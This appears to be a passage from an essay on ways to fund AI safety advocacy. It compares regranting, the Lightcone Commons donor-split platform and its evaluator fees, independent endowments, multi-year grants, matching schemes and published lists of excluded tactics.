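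Freedom can also lead to careless grants. Young (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, 2026) worried that the field was returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. He wanted a way to report problems that would account for their effects on the wider field, but feared that it might discourage people from speaking or acting. Chen suggested an "AI safety court" to settle allegations for the field's many organisations. It could help funders share warnings about dangerous people, though if one sponsor dominated the court, it would have the same problem as a field with a dominant funder.

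Lightcone Commons spreads funding decisions across more people. Habryka (2026) explained in *Lightcone Commons* that donors can choose grants themselves or follow evaluators they trust, and keep full control of their money. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $10 million wants a protest group to receive $90,000, and a second donor with $5 million wants it to receive $150,000. They share the first $90,000, paying $60,000 and $30,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $60,000. Donors can preview the split before they commit, which gives them less reason to wait for someone else to pay.

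No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant, which protects unpopular tactics but leaves the platform open to the unilateralist's curse. Evaluators can share and debate their assessments, so a worried donor can try to persuade an enthusiastic one. The first group of evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who publicly campaign for a halt to superintelligence. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, or $100,000 on $5 million, which gives them a mild incentive to recommend what large donors already like.

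The donors were less varied than the evaluators. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors provided as much, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Together, these sums made up about three-fifths of the roughly $24 million on Habryka's tentative list. The platform could make Moskovitz's giving more varied if he follows evaluators who disagree with Coefficient, but he could still withdraw before the final commitment.

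The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in different judges another way, by letting applicants ask the recommenders on its separate Freedom and Fairness tracks to consider their proposals. A funder could create a similar track for outside work and appoint experienced organisers to judge it. Habryka rejected special tracks for Lightcone Commons because he wanted the platform to be neutral, but a donor there can still bring in an organiser as an evaluator.

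A donor gives up the most control by creating an independent endowment. The trustees could fund a campaign the donor came to dislike, and the donor couldn't cut their budget. Vitalik Buterin's gift gave the Future of Life Institute much the same independence. An endowment that spends 5% of its assets each year would need $400 million to give away $20 million a year. People who expect dangerous AI soon might prefer one that spends everything within ten years, which would need about $200 million, ignoring investment returns. Critics might still blame the donor for the trustees' choices, as Moskovitz's colleagues warned him.

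Unrestricted multi-year grants let a group move money from a report to a rally without asking the donor. They also suit the American rules on foundations and lobbying. But the donor still chooses the group, and a donor who funds only research institutes this way will mostly get more research. The group may also become cautious as renewal approaches. A donor could reduce this pressure by promising an extra year of funding if it decides not to renew.

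Matching gives small donors some influence over a large donor's money. The funder could match only the first $500 of each person's gifts, so that one rich supporter couldn't use up the match. A thousand people who gave $100 each would then bring in $100,000 of matching money, while Greg Colbourn's $90,000 gift to PauseAI US would have brought in $500. Matching rewards groups for finding supporters, and their success is evidence of public backing but not of a sound strategy. Matching can also be misleading. One reader of Habryka's post noted that the donors who provide the match would often have given the money anyway, and that it would be odd for Coefficient's grants to match gifts Moskovitz made through Lightcone Commons.

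A funder that wants to keep all its control can at least say what it won't fund. Good Ventures could publish a list of excluded tactics, update it when its views changed, and say whether each exclusion was due to legal limits, concern for its reputation, a conflict of interest or doubts about effectiveness. Hostile journalists might quote the list, but other donors would know which refusals reflected doubts about effectiveness, and organisers could avoid applying for grants they had no chance of getting.
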